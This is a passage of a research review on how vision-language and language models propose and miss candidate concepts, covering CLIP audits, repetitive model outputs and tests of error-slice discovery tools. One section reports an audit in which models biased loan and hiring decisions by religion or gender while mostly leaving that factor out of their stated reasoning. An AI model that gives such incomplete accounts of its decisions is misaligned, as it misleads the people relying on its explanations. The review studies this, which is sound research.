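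Massiceti and colleagues tested CLIP on videos by 67 blind or low-vision people, who had filmed 486 of their own belongings, each first alone and then among other things. CLIP chose each object's name from 20 options, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The researchers compared objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille displays, with objects that everyone uses. They also replaced the names with descriptions written by GPT-4, and in another test used five example pictures of each object instead of any text.

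| What CLIP compares the picture with | Assistive objects, alone | Other objects, alone | Assistive objects, in clutter | Other objects, in clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 41.8% | 58.9% | 25.8% | 50.9% |
| A description by GPT-4 | 50.1% | 57.0% | 34.2% | 49.4% |
| Five example pictures | 86.2% | 88.3% | 54.5% | 69.1% |

With five example pictures, the gap for objects filmed alone almost disappeared. CLIP's image features therefore distinguished the objects quite well, and most of the problem was with the names. In cluttered scenes, a gap of nearly 15 points remained, and using up to 40 examples did not remove it. The test was easier than recognising guide canes in general, because the example pictures apparently showed the same individual object as the test pictures.

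Massiceti and colleagues attribute the gap partly to rarity, because captions in three large collections mention assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than other objects. This figure probably overstates the difference because it is an average per search term, and uncommon synonyms lower the average. They searched for 15 names for each group of assistive objects but only two for each group of other objects. Dividing their totals by the approximate number of groups instead gives a difference of about a factor of two. Rarity may still matter, but it's doubtful that it explains a gap of this size.

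CLIP was also 7.1 points more accurate when a prompt gave an object's colour ("yellow mug") than when it gave the material ("plastic cup"). Blind people often describe objects by touch, so using CLIP to score a list may undervalue the properties they had in mind.

### Labels for people

Some concepts are common in the training data but mixed up with ideas about a group of people. In *Evaluating CLIP*, an OpenAI audit, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP choose a label for each of 10,000 portraits. The options were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels (such as "thief") and four non-human labels (such as "animal" and "gorilla").

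CLIP gave non-human labels to 14.4% of pictures of Black people and to no more than 7.6% of pictures of any other racial group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of pictures of men and 9.8% of pictures of women. These labels were most common for pictures of White people (24.9%) and Indian people (24.4%), so the errors didn't simply follow a familiar stereotype.

Part of the problem was the list of labels. CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19, but only 14.7% after Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child". For people in their thirties, the figure hardly changed (13.9% to 13.4%). When a fixed list lacks the right label, the model assigns the pictures another label from the list. This is a serious problem for hypothesis enumeration, because someone who reads "suspicious person" among the candidates can't tell that it is there because "child"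 is missing.

In another test, Agarwal and colleagues used photographs of members of the US Congress and recorded every label whose probability exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 4%, CLIP applied "executive" to men but not to women. At 0.5%, it applied the label to both, but "nanny" and "housekeeper" also started to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A tool that lists only the strongest labels could therefore omit "executive" if the labelled pictures mostly show women, and lowering the threshold to include it would also let in the stereotypes.

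More data does not seem to solve this problem. Wang and colleagues found that increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs had no effect on their models' associations between gender and occupation, although the differences in accuracy between income groups and regions became smaller.

### Generative models and language models

Parashar and colleagues found that GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, did not recognise a night snake and that the image generator DALL-E 3 could not draw one. Current models may well do better, but how often a concept appears in training data still seems to affect their performance. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) compares generative models' accuracy on each emotion with how often its name occurs in Google Books. The two correlated strongly in both English and Chinese. Book counts are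 only a rough proxy for training data, so the evidence is suggestive.

The pictures an image generator produces can show what it associates with a word. Basu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on LAION, for pictures of objects in particular countries, such as "a car in India". It often produced old, dilapidated cars, while real pictures from India showed many kinds. Across countries, the generated pictures looked fairly realistic but covered almost none of the variety in the real ones. Basu and colleagues also cite work by Schwöbel and colleagues in which language models predicted some countries less often than their English-speaking populations would suggest. A language model that rarely mentions a country is probably also less likely to suggest concepts specific to it.

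CLIP measures such failures poorly. *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests the cultural competence of generative models by having them write stories about pictures. CLIP's similarity scores for the stories showed no clear geographic pattern in their relation to cultural distance, while a simple measure of word overlap showed clear regional clusters.

### A guide cane on the list of candidates

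The audits contain examples of three different gaps. The features probably did not represent some landmarks. CLIP's features distinguished most assistive objects, but the objects' names worked badly as labels. Labels for people were mixed with stereotypes about groups, so even the right phrase may score well partly because of which group the people in the pictures belong to.

Suppose blind people send in photographs of hallways, and volunteers label the ones that contain a guide cane, a long, light cane that people sweep along the ground to detect obstacles. Every positive picture shows a guide cane, and no picture shows a walking stick, which is a shorter cane for support. The audits suggest that a proposer would return candidates like these:

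| Candidate | Reason to expect it | Picture that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "Walking stick" | DALL-E 2 drew a walking stick when asked for a guide cane | A wooden walking stick |
| "White pole" | CLIP handles colours better than materials, and the phrase is short | A white broom handle |
| "Elderly person" | CLIP's labels for people depend on age | An elderly person with empty hands |
| "Guide cane" | A language model probably knows the phrase | A folded guide cane on a shelf |

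All four candidates may fit the labelled pictures if most of the cane users are old. The right candidate, "guide cane", can still lose if CLIP does the scoring, simply because CLIP represents the phrase poorly. Suppose CLIP's answers for "guide cane" agree with 75 of 100 held-out labels, and its answers for "walking stick" agree with 90. If labellers make mistakes 10% of the time, Bayes' rule then favours "walking stick" by $9^{15}$, or about 200 trillion, to one.

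Heads might do better, since five example pictures were enough to separate assistive objects from most others. But Massiceti and colleagues chose the 19 wrong options from everyday objects, so their result doesn't show that CLIP's features distinguish guide canes from walking sticks. If the unlabelled pictures contain no walking sticks, nothing would make two heads classify walking sticks differently.

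A few extra pictures can show which kind of gap is responsible. A probe trained on several different guide canes and walking sticks would help tell a bad name from missing features. If the score for "guide cane" rises for an elderly person with empty hands, the concept is mixed with a stereotype. A bad name calls for a better phrase or example pictures, missing features call for another encoder, and a stereotype calls for pictures that vary the people independently of the canes.

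### Concepts that the audits leave out

An audit can find that a model fails on a concept, such as guide canes, only if the audit's makers included that concept, and many of their choices favour things that exist everywhere. To test models on Dollar Street, researchers matched 96 of its 289 topics to ImageNet classes and dropped the rest, which reduced the photographs from 38,479 to 21,536. Items with no counterpart in ImageNet therefore could not count as failures. Udandarao and colleagues took all their concepts from existing test datasets. Basu and colleagues deliberately left out categories like food and festivals because they take different forms in different cultures. This made the counts comparable but excluded many of the concepts most likely to be missing.

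Audits also usually name the concept for the model, so they don't measure how likely the model is to propose it, and neither do the tests with matched captions. For example, in the cultural tests that *CultureCLIP* (2025) describes, the model chooses between statements that already contain the right concept or country.

It helps to let the people concerned choose the concepts. For MaRVL, another of the datasets that Pouget and colleagues used, native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and the pictures. Worldwide training data improved accuracy for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili, a disparity that the average gain of 1.7 points doesn't show.

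Who chooses the labels matters more for finding these gaps than who takes the pictures. Over 11,000 blind people contributed to VizWiz, one of the datasets in the study by Massiceti and colleagues, but its 200 labels come from ImageNet and include no assistive objects. CLIP's weakness on assistive objects showed up only in the other dataset, where blind people chose which objects to film. The objects CLIP recognised worst included Braille note-takers, talking book devices and gadgets that beep when a cup is full.

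## Experiments on the lists that language models propose

A proposer has to come up with the candidates itself, and language models often fail to mention things they have clearly learned. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) prints five of GPT-4o's answers to a request to name one winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize. Four of the answers were Maryam Mirzakhani and one was Terence Tao. Eight people given the same request gave seven different names. GPT-4o could almost certainly answer questions about the other winners, so the repetition is much better evidence of what it would put on a list than of what it has learned.

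### Facts that a model encodes but does not recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured this gap for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model, given the original passage up to the missing detail, could usually supply that detail. They counted it as known only if the model also usually got four separate questions right without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but the best models failed to recall 25% to 33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. When models could reason first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly.

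The strict definition of knowing accounts for part of the gap. A model with an independent 93% chance of answering each question correctly would miss at least one of the four for a quarter of the facts. But the failures were also systematic. Recall was much worse for obscure facts than for popular ones, while encoding was only slightly worse.

Two of the four questions reversed the fact, and models used to be known for doing badly on such questions. A model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first concert, but fail to answer which band played its first concert at that club. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. So the models had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it, whereas many researchers had thought that models store facts in one direction only.

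Early language models such as BERT also had trouble with word order and negation, and often completed a sentence the same way with or without the word "not". Current models seem to have largely overcome such problems in text. The models that Dan tested, for example, tracked which object was where almost perfectly when given written coordinates. If such a model leaves a relation off a list of candidates, it can probably still represent that relation.

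*Inside-Out* (2025) reports extreme cases in which a model never produced the correct answer to a question in 1,000 attempts, yet a probe of its internal states ranked that answer above every wrong one. The model's chance of producing such an answer was probably below 0.3% per attempt. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a simpler test, which gives the model the first token (a word or part of one) of the right answer and checks whether it can finish the answer, with wrong first tokens as a control. This test can distinguish a concept the model lacks from one it has but doesn't mention, but the tester has to know the concept already.

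### Descriptions written from a class name

Many systems that build on CLIP ask a language model to describe each class, then compare every image with the descriptions. For "strawberry", the language model might write "red" and "has seeds". Its input includes the class name but no pictures. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (July 2026) tested how much such descriptions contribute by removing the class name from CLIP's text input. They compared GPT-3's descriptions with attributes they chose by scoring a large pool of phrases against labelled ImageNet pictures.

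| Text that CLIP compares with each image | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Class name alone | 55.3% |
| Class name with GPT-3's descriptions | 59.5% |
| GPT-3's descriptions without the class name | 15.5% |
| Five attributes per class, chosen with images from GPT-3's descriptions | 19.4% |
| Five attributes per class, chosen with images from a larger pool | 23.8% |
| No limit on attributes, GPT-3's descriptions | 18.1% |
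| No limit on attributes, larger pool | 45.5% |

The results of Gare and colleagues suggest that both the vocabulary and the way of choosing attributes matter, and that the vocabulary matters more, although they conclude that only the way of choosing does. With five attributes per class, choosing them with images added 3.9 points and the larger vocabulary added another 4.4. Without that limit, the larger vocabulary added 27 points. The image-based method also used class labels, which GPT-3 never had. So GPT-3's lists left out many useful phrases, and the useful ones they included were hard to find among the rest.

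Descriptions generated from a class name cover what is typical of the class. Every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless drawing, so a description that includes "red" counts against all of them. Listing typical features would be a bigger problem with an ambiguous label. A language model asked to describe a tank would probably mention tracks and a gun turret but not sunny weather, because nothing in the word "tank" suggests that all the labelled tanks are in the sun.

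Examining the images can reveal such accidental features. Gare and colleagues averaged the attribute scores of the pictures in a collection and subtracted the averages for ordinary ImageNet pictures. For the drawings, "colorless", "gray" and "cartoon" were among the attributes that rose most. The same subtraction between the tank pictures and the forest pictures would probably rank the weather near the top, if the pool of attributes included a phrase for it.

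### Why accuracy is a poor measure of a list

Descriptions that score only 15.5% without the class name still add four points when used with it. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, had already found that such gains depend little on what the descriptions mean. They replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m", giving CLIP phrases like "a photo of a waffle, which has foot loud". CLIP's average score over eight datasets was 57.34% with class names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. For a larger CLIP model, the descriptions scored 69.14% and the random text 68.95%. Averaging over many phrases that contain the class name seems to help, whatever else they contain.

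Accuracy does not always reveal wrong descriptions. Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists between classes, so that each class got the description of another. Average accuracy fell to 55.03%, but it barely changed for a dataset of bird species (52.47% to 52.52%), and for pet breeds it fell only from 86.54% to 86.28%.

Two lists with the same accuracy can also change CLIP's answers on different images. If one list corrects 6% of the answers and makes 5% wrong, and another corrects 2% and makes 1% wrong, both raise accuracy by one percentage point. Roth and colleagues found something similar. GPT-3's descriptions changed many more answers than random text did, even on datasets where the random text scored higher.

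A trained classifier makes the problem worse. Suppose an image has an embedding $v$ with 1,024 dimensions, and a concept bottleneck model scores it against 1,024 phrases. If the phrases' embeddings are the rows of a matrix $T$, the scores are $s=Tv$. As long as $T$ has an inverse, every linear classifier on the embedding has an exact copy that uses only the scores:

$$w^\top v=(w^\top T^{-1})\,s.$$

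This works even when the phrases are meaningless. Gare and colleagues trained such classifiers on ImageNet and got 71.1% accuracy with real attributes and 65.4% with random strings, compared with 73.1% for the embedding itself. Real attributes did 5.7 points better than random strings, perhaps because they are easier to learn from.

And when labels are ambiguous, a list without the intended concept can score as well on the labelled pictures as a list with it.

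### Attributes of the background

Lists based on class names contain some accidental features. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) asked a language model what a mountain bike looks like and got "trees" and "road" along with "wheels". They checked the attributes for four datasets by hand and marked 6.06% as spurious, meaning attributes that often appear with an object but aren't part of it. When they told the language model to focus on the object itself, the share fell only to 5.76%.

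Tian and colleagues wanted to remove such attributes, and doing so by hand raised accuracy on new classes from 66.1% to 67.7%. But these attributes are among the most useful entries for hypothesis enumeration. If a label for pictures of mountain bikes means "outdoors", then "trees" is much closer to the answer than "wheels". About 94% of the list describes the object, so it offers few candidates for a label that refers to the setting. Asking separately for objects, settings, lighting and printed text might help more than rewording one request. But the experiment tried only this kind of instruction, and newer models may follow it better.

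### Repeated answers from one model

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring coverage directly. It tests language models on problems for which a program can list every valid hypothesis. One task is to find all the arrangements of stacked blocks that look the same from above. The paper measures validity (the share of proposals that fit the data), uniqueness (the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal) and recovery (the share of all valid hypotheses that the model found).

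As the number of valid hypotheses grew, validity often stayed high, but uniqueness and recovery fell. Models that reason before answering generally did better, but they had the same problem. One task required logical formulas with "and", "or" and "not", so the high validity is indirect evidence that these models can handle negation.

If a model proposes hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h)$ each time, and there are $M$ valid hypotheses, the expected recovery after $N$ independent draws is

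$$\frac1M\sum_{h}\big(1-(1-p(h))^N\big).$$

If a model puts 98% of its probability on five of 100 valid hypotheses and spreads the remaining 2% equally over the other 95, it will find about seven different hypotheses in 100 draws and about 23 in 1,000. A model that gave all 100 equal probability would find about 63 in 100 draws. Chen and colleagues usually drew as many samples as there were valid hypotheses, so recovery below 100% does not by itself show that a model proposes too narrow a range. Many of their hypotheses also differ only in details, such as the height of one stack, and missing one of those is less serious than missing a whole concept.

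Zhang and colleagues measured how much models repeat themselves when answering 1,100 ordinary requests. A classifier trained on human judgements decided whether two answers were different enough for a reader to benefit from seeing both. Out of ten answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 different ones on average and GPT-4o gave 2.88. The largest Llama 3 model gave 3.20 and the smallest 6.74, though the small model's answers were less useful overall than GPT-4o's. So a more capable model may give less varied answers. The classifier agreed with people on only 79% of test pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

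### The same answers from different models

Pooling lists from several models helps only if the models make different suggestions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of the model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, and two models from the same company once wrote an identical motto. "Time is a river" dominated all the models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time.

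Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

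The original study also had no comparison with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026), a follow-up with 23 models and 13 languages, includes one.

| Pair of answers | Jiang and colleagues; Schaeffer and colleagues | *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same request | Average above 0.8 in 79% of cases | 0.857 |
| Different models, same request | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.750 |
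| Different people, same request | – | 0.657 |
| Different ideas, same request | Median 0.70 to 0.72 | – |
| Unrelated requests | About 0.11 | – |

The fairest comparison in the table is between different models (0.750) and different people (0.657). Models seem to be more alike than people are. But switching to another model (0.750) still adds more variety than asking the same one again (0.857).

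Embeddings are a rough measure of whether two answers contain the same idea, so Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each of 750 metaphors compares time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and 36 other comparisons shared the rest, with some overlap. A standard way to summarise such a distribution is the effective number of ideas,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

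where $p_i$ is the share of idea $i$. It equals 3 if three ideas are equally common. For the time metaphors it was 6.23, but only 1.86 among answers that gave a single metaphor. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. (Those answers came mostly from five of the 15 models.)

For hypothesis enumeration, this suggests that asking for several candidates reaches ideas that repeatedly asking for one would miss. Zhang and colleagues found the same for three models. When they kept asking for a different answer and left all the earlier ones in view, the models gave about as many different answers as eight people did. Those people were the paper's own authors, who may be more alike than most groups, so matching them is a fairly weak test. Still, it is the best evidence that a narrow set of answers doesn't reflect a narrow set of concepts.

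Rewording the request has less effect. Zhang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompt or telling the model to give unique answers helped little. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings, including one that asked the model to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. The most effective wordings lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but none clearly increased the number of ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompts can make individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still give similar ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), models that played people of various backgrounds produced less varied metaphors than any of the human groups. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, added variety but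 made the text less fluent.

In *Alien Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro a list of about 2,500 ideas from machine learning papers and asked for new but feasible combinations of three. They repeated the request 300 times for each model, shuffling the list each time, and both models kept returning to a small set of ideas. A much smaller model, trained on which ideas occur together in papers, used more of the list, and its combinations shared more ideas with real papers. So a model may not suggest a phrase even when it is in the model's vocabulary, or even in its prompt.

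### Candidate explanations for a model's decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a language model's list to search for factors that influence other models' decisions. The "blind spot" in the title is a gap in a model's stated reasoning, not in a proposer's list. They had seven models decide whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. Another language model read 30 of the applications for each task and suggested factors that might affect the decisions. To test a factor, their program made two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and counted how often the decision changed in each direction.

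The search reported a factor only if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring decisions, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans. The search also found some factors that an earlier study of the same job applications had missed or that nobody had listed in advance. QwQ-32B was 4 percentage points more likely to invite applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. Both Gemma 3 models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

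Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. For two applications with identical finances, it described the same level of debt as a serious problem in one and acceptable in the other. The model must have represented religion, since it affected the decisions, but the stated reasons usually left it out. Models differ widely in how often they mention a factor. GPT-4.1 mentioned one factor related to race in its stated reasoning in 6% of ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67.5%. Asking a model why it made a decision is therefore a poor way to list the candidate explanations.

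Asking another model to suggest factors worked better, but its list also had gaps. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias goes untested if the language model doesn't propose it. That model saw only 1% to 2% of the applications and none of the decisions. This kept the suggestions separate from the test data, but a surprising pattern in the decisions could not prompt a new suggestion. BC-LLM, by contrast, shows its language model some of the labels.

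The later steps shortened the list further. A quality check removed 42% of the candidates, mostly because their edits changed more than the factor in question, and some of these candidates may have been real biases that were hard to isolate. Lengthening the list, even with near copies, also makes every real effect harder to confirm. To limit false alarms, Arcuschin and colleagues divided the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of candidates, so each of 10 candidates would need a p-value below 0.005, and each of 100 would need one below 0.0005.

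Many of the factors were near copies of each other. Of the 13 reported for hiring, six are versions of gender and six are versions of race or ethnicity, partly because each model had a separate search. Five runs on one model's loan decisions found a gender bias every time but a preference for proficient English only four times, so a single run can miss a factor that other runs find.

In the published results, "n.s." can mean either that a factor had no significant effect on a model or that nobody tested it because it wasn't on that model's list. Researchers can set aside a factor that was tested and had no clear effect, at least for now, but one that was never listed remains as plausible as it was before the search.

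## Tests of discovery tools on planted answers

Researchers who plant the answer themselves can tell whether a tool listed it and then rejected it or never listed it. They build a fault into a classifier, or a difference between two sets of pictures, and count how often a discovery tool reports it. These counts are the most direct evidence about coverage.

Many of these tools look for error slices, coherent groups of inputs on which a classifier fails. They embed the images, cluster them by their embeddings and by the classifier's mistakes, and return the groups with many errors. If one group is mostly images of zebras with people, one hypothesis is that the classifier fails on such images.

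### Faults planted in pictures of squares

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) ran the most careful early test, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. "Blindspot" is their term for an error slice. They generated simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and trained classifiers to detect whether a picture contained a square. To plant an error slice, they gave the wrong label to every training picture that fitted a description, such as a small orange square and a striped circle on a grey background. The classifiers then got nearly every picture in the slice wrong and 99% of the others right, so other large faults were unlikely.

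They made 100 configurations, each with one to three slices, and defined each slice by five to seven features. A tool could return ten groups of images per configuration. A group $G_k$ belonged to a slice $S$ if at least 80% of its images came from that slice, and the tool had found the slice if the groups belonging to it contained at least 80% of the slice's images:

$$\frac{|G_k\cap S|}{|G_k|}\ge 0.8,\qquad \frac{\big|\big(\bigcup_k G_k\big)\cap S\big|}{|S|}\ge 0.8.$$

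The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that a tool finds. Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on photographs from COCO, with slices such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%. In a smaller test on OpenImages, another photo collection, each slice was a kind of bird, and a tool had to find only 30% of the slice's images.

| Tool | Features it searches | Synthetic pictures | COCO photographs | OpenImages photographs |
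|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | A separate, adversarially robust model | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own, reduced to two dimensions | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

PlaneSpot is the researchers' own tool. On the synthetic pictures, at most 9% of the groups a tool returned belonged to no planted slice, so omissions were a much bigger problem than false alarms. On COCO, even the best tool missed about half the slices despite the looser thresholds.

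The use of photographs is only part of the reason for the lower rates on COCO, because the planted faults there could also be much weaker. Plumb and colleagues kept a configuration if the classifier recognised at least 20 percentage points fewer of the objects inside the slice than outside it, whereas the synthetic faults lowered accuracy from 99% to almost zero. Classifiers trained on photographs also have natural faults, which a tool may report instead of the planted ones.

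All four tools found a smaller share of the slices when a classifier had more of them, on both kinds of picture. Earlier benchmarks mostly planted a single fault, so their results were probably too optimistic. More detailed slices were also harder to find, except for Spotlight on the synthetic pictures.

The published rates also depend on tuning that an ordinary user could not do. Plumb and colleagues chose each tool's main setting using 20 separate configurations whose faults they knew. On these configurations, Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.88 at two neighbouring settings, but 0.49 at half the lower setting and 0.48 at twice the higher one. Spotlight's ability to find simple and detailed slices also differed between the two neighbouring settings, so a run at one may miss a fault that a run at the other would find.

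Faults were hard to plant. When Plumb and colleagues left a slice out of the training data instead of mislabelling it, none of 50 classifiers learned the intended fault. When they mislabelled half of the slice, 36 of 50 learned it, and when they mislabelled 30%, only five did. The main results therefore describe faults caused by consistently wrong labels, and these faults may look different in the features from faults that arise naturally.

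### Why tools missed faults that depend on position

Plumb and colleagues also compared slices defined by a particular feature with slices defined without it. All four tools were less likely to find a slice if it depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. The paper calls this feature relative position, but it describes where one object is in the frame, so it is simpler than a relation between objects such as "left of". The kind of feature that defined a slice generally mattered more for Barlow and Domino, which take their features from another model, than for the two tools that use the classifier's own.

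CLIP does badly on spatial relations, but weak embeddings cannot explain all of the tools' failures. If the classifier gets certain pictures wrong when the square is in the upper half and right when it is in the lower half, its own features must carry some information about the square's position. PlaneSpot and Spotlight search these features and still had trouble, so their clustering must be at least partly responsible. For Domino and Barlow, the experiment cannot distinguish a feature missing from the embeddings from one that the clustering overlooked. A linear probe for position on each set of features would have helped to separate these explanations. COCO lacks the annotations needed to repeat this comparison on photographs.

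There is more direct evidence that clustering loses information. Suppose a classifier has two error slices of 100 pictures each, and a tool returns all 200 pictures as one group. Every picture is a real error, but only 50% come from either slice, so the discovery rate is zero. This kind of merging accounted for 33% to 57% of the pictures in missed slices, depending on the tool. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map for the ten configurations where it merged the most, and in eight of them they could easily see that the slices were separate. The discovery rate can therefore be low even when the features represent the concepts well.

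### CLIP's features and the classifier's own

On the synthetic pictures, Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's, when Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP's features with the classifier's own. They suggest that CLIP works better on photographs because it was trained on similar images. Domino beat Spotlight on the COCO photographs, but CLIP may not be the reason, since the two tools also cluster differently and PlaneSpot did at least as well as Domino without CLIP.

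*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers a better comparison on photographs. The researchers planted faults in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The faults involved rare subgroups, wrong labels, or a correlation between the label and something else. The researchers kept the clustering method the same and changed only the features. For classifiers trained on photographs, the share of a group's top ten pictures that belonged to the planted slice was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP's features than with the classifier's own. Features from BiT, an image model trained without captions, also beat the classifier's own, which suggests that the advantage came more from broad pretraining than from language.

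The advantage was much smaller for faults caused by correlations, which are the most relevant to ambiguous labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a classifier that relies on a correlated property is likely to represent it in its own features. For example, a classifier that learned brightness from the tank pictures should have brightness in its features. For these faults, sorting the pictures by their true label and the classifier's answer worked better than Domino's clustering.

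However, tools that sort by mistakes need a classifier that makes some. The planted correlations had strengths of 0.2 to 0.8, so the data always contained exceptions. If brightness and tanks always go together in the labelled pictures, the classifier gets them all right and leaves no errors to cluster. These tools can help only after someone has labelled pictures in which one concept appears without the other.

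Training several heads to disagree avoids that requirement because the heads need only unlabelled exceptions, but the results also depend heavily on the pretrained model. Benoit and colleagues tested such methods on Waterbirds, which has photographs of birds against land and water backgrounds, and on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in different styles. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The best pretrained model varied with the unlabelled pictures, and training more heads did not solve the problem. Extra heads apparently help little if the pretrained features lead all of them to the wrong concepts.

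### From a group of pictures to a hypothesis

Someone still has to say what the pictures in a group have in common. Domino uses text matching for this. It averages the CLIP embeddings of the group, subtracts the average for the most common class in it, and returns the phrase $t$ that maximises

$$t\cdot(\bar z_{\text{group}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}).$$

The subtraction removes what the group shares with the rest of its class. On photographs, the name of the planted slice or a synonym ranked first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of fault, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. These figures measure fairly directly how often a short list drawn from a fixed vocabulary includes the right name. They are probably generous, because the names came from ImageNet's classes and from attributes of faces, which people tend to mention in captions. Eyuboglu and colleagues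 ask whether the method is more likely to miss underrepresented groups, but this can't be determined from their averages.

People can also supply names. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of 20 pictures to 15 computer science students, who wrote one hypothesis for each group about where an image model failed. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

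By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. In the study by Plumb and colleagues, PlaneSpot did better than Domino. Domino may have done better here because people find it easier to describe the similarities that CLIP represents, but the tools differ in too many ways to be sure.

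A group of pictures that looks coherent can still mislead. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises the zebra in 90% of pictures that also show people. A tool that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and a reader would conclude that the classifier always fails on such pictures. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the number of pictures that fitted a hypothesis barely correlated with whether it was correct. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, about the same as the overall rate for the two tools.

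Three students saw each group. All three gave the same hypothesis, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the groups from the two tools, and they gave three different ones for 30%. On average, each group got about two different hypotheses, so asking several people is an easy way to get a longer list.

The faults in this study were natural, so nobody knows how many the students missed. CLIP may also have affected which hypotheses counted. The researchers used it to rank candidate photographs for each hypothesis before checking them by hand, and they excluded 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 suitable photographs for each. A hypothesis about a relation that CLIP handles badly would be more likely to be excluded.

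### Differences proposed from captions

A tool that compares two sets of pictures could work directly on the positive and negative examples of an ambiguous label, because it doesn't need a classifier's mistakes. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called VisDiff. An image model captions 20 pictures from each set, and GPT-4 suggests ten differences based on the captions. After three rounds with different pictures, CLIP scores how well each suggestion matches each picture in both sets, and VisDiff ranks the suggestions by how well their scores separate the sets.

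The test had 187 pairs of image sets with a known difference. Thirty-seven pairs differed mostly in style, such as sketches versus photographs. For each of the other 150, GPT-4 wrote two descriptions at one of three levels of difficulty, and the pictures came from a web search. A hard pair might be sushi with salmon and sushi with tuna. GPT-4 also scored the answers, giving 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one. These are the average scores on the 50 hard pairs, for the top suggestion and for the best of the top five.

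| Source of suggestions | Ranking | Top suggestion | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from captions | CLIP | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4, from captions | None | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, from captions | LLaVA-1.5, yes or no for each picture | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, from captions | Language model reading the captions | 0.31 | 0.61 |
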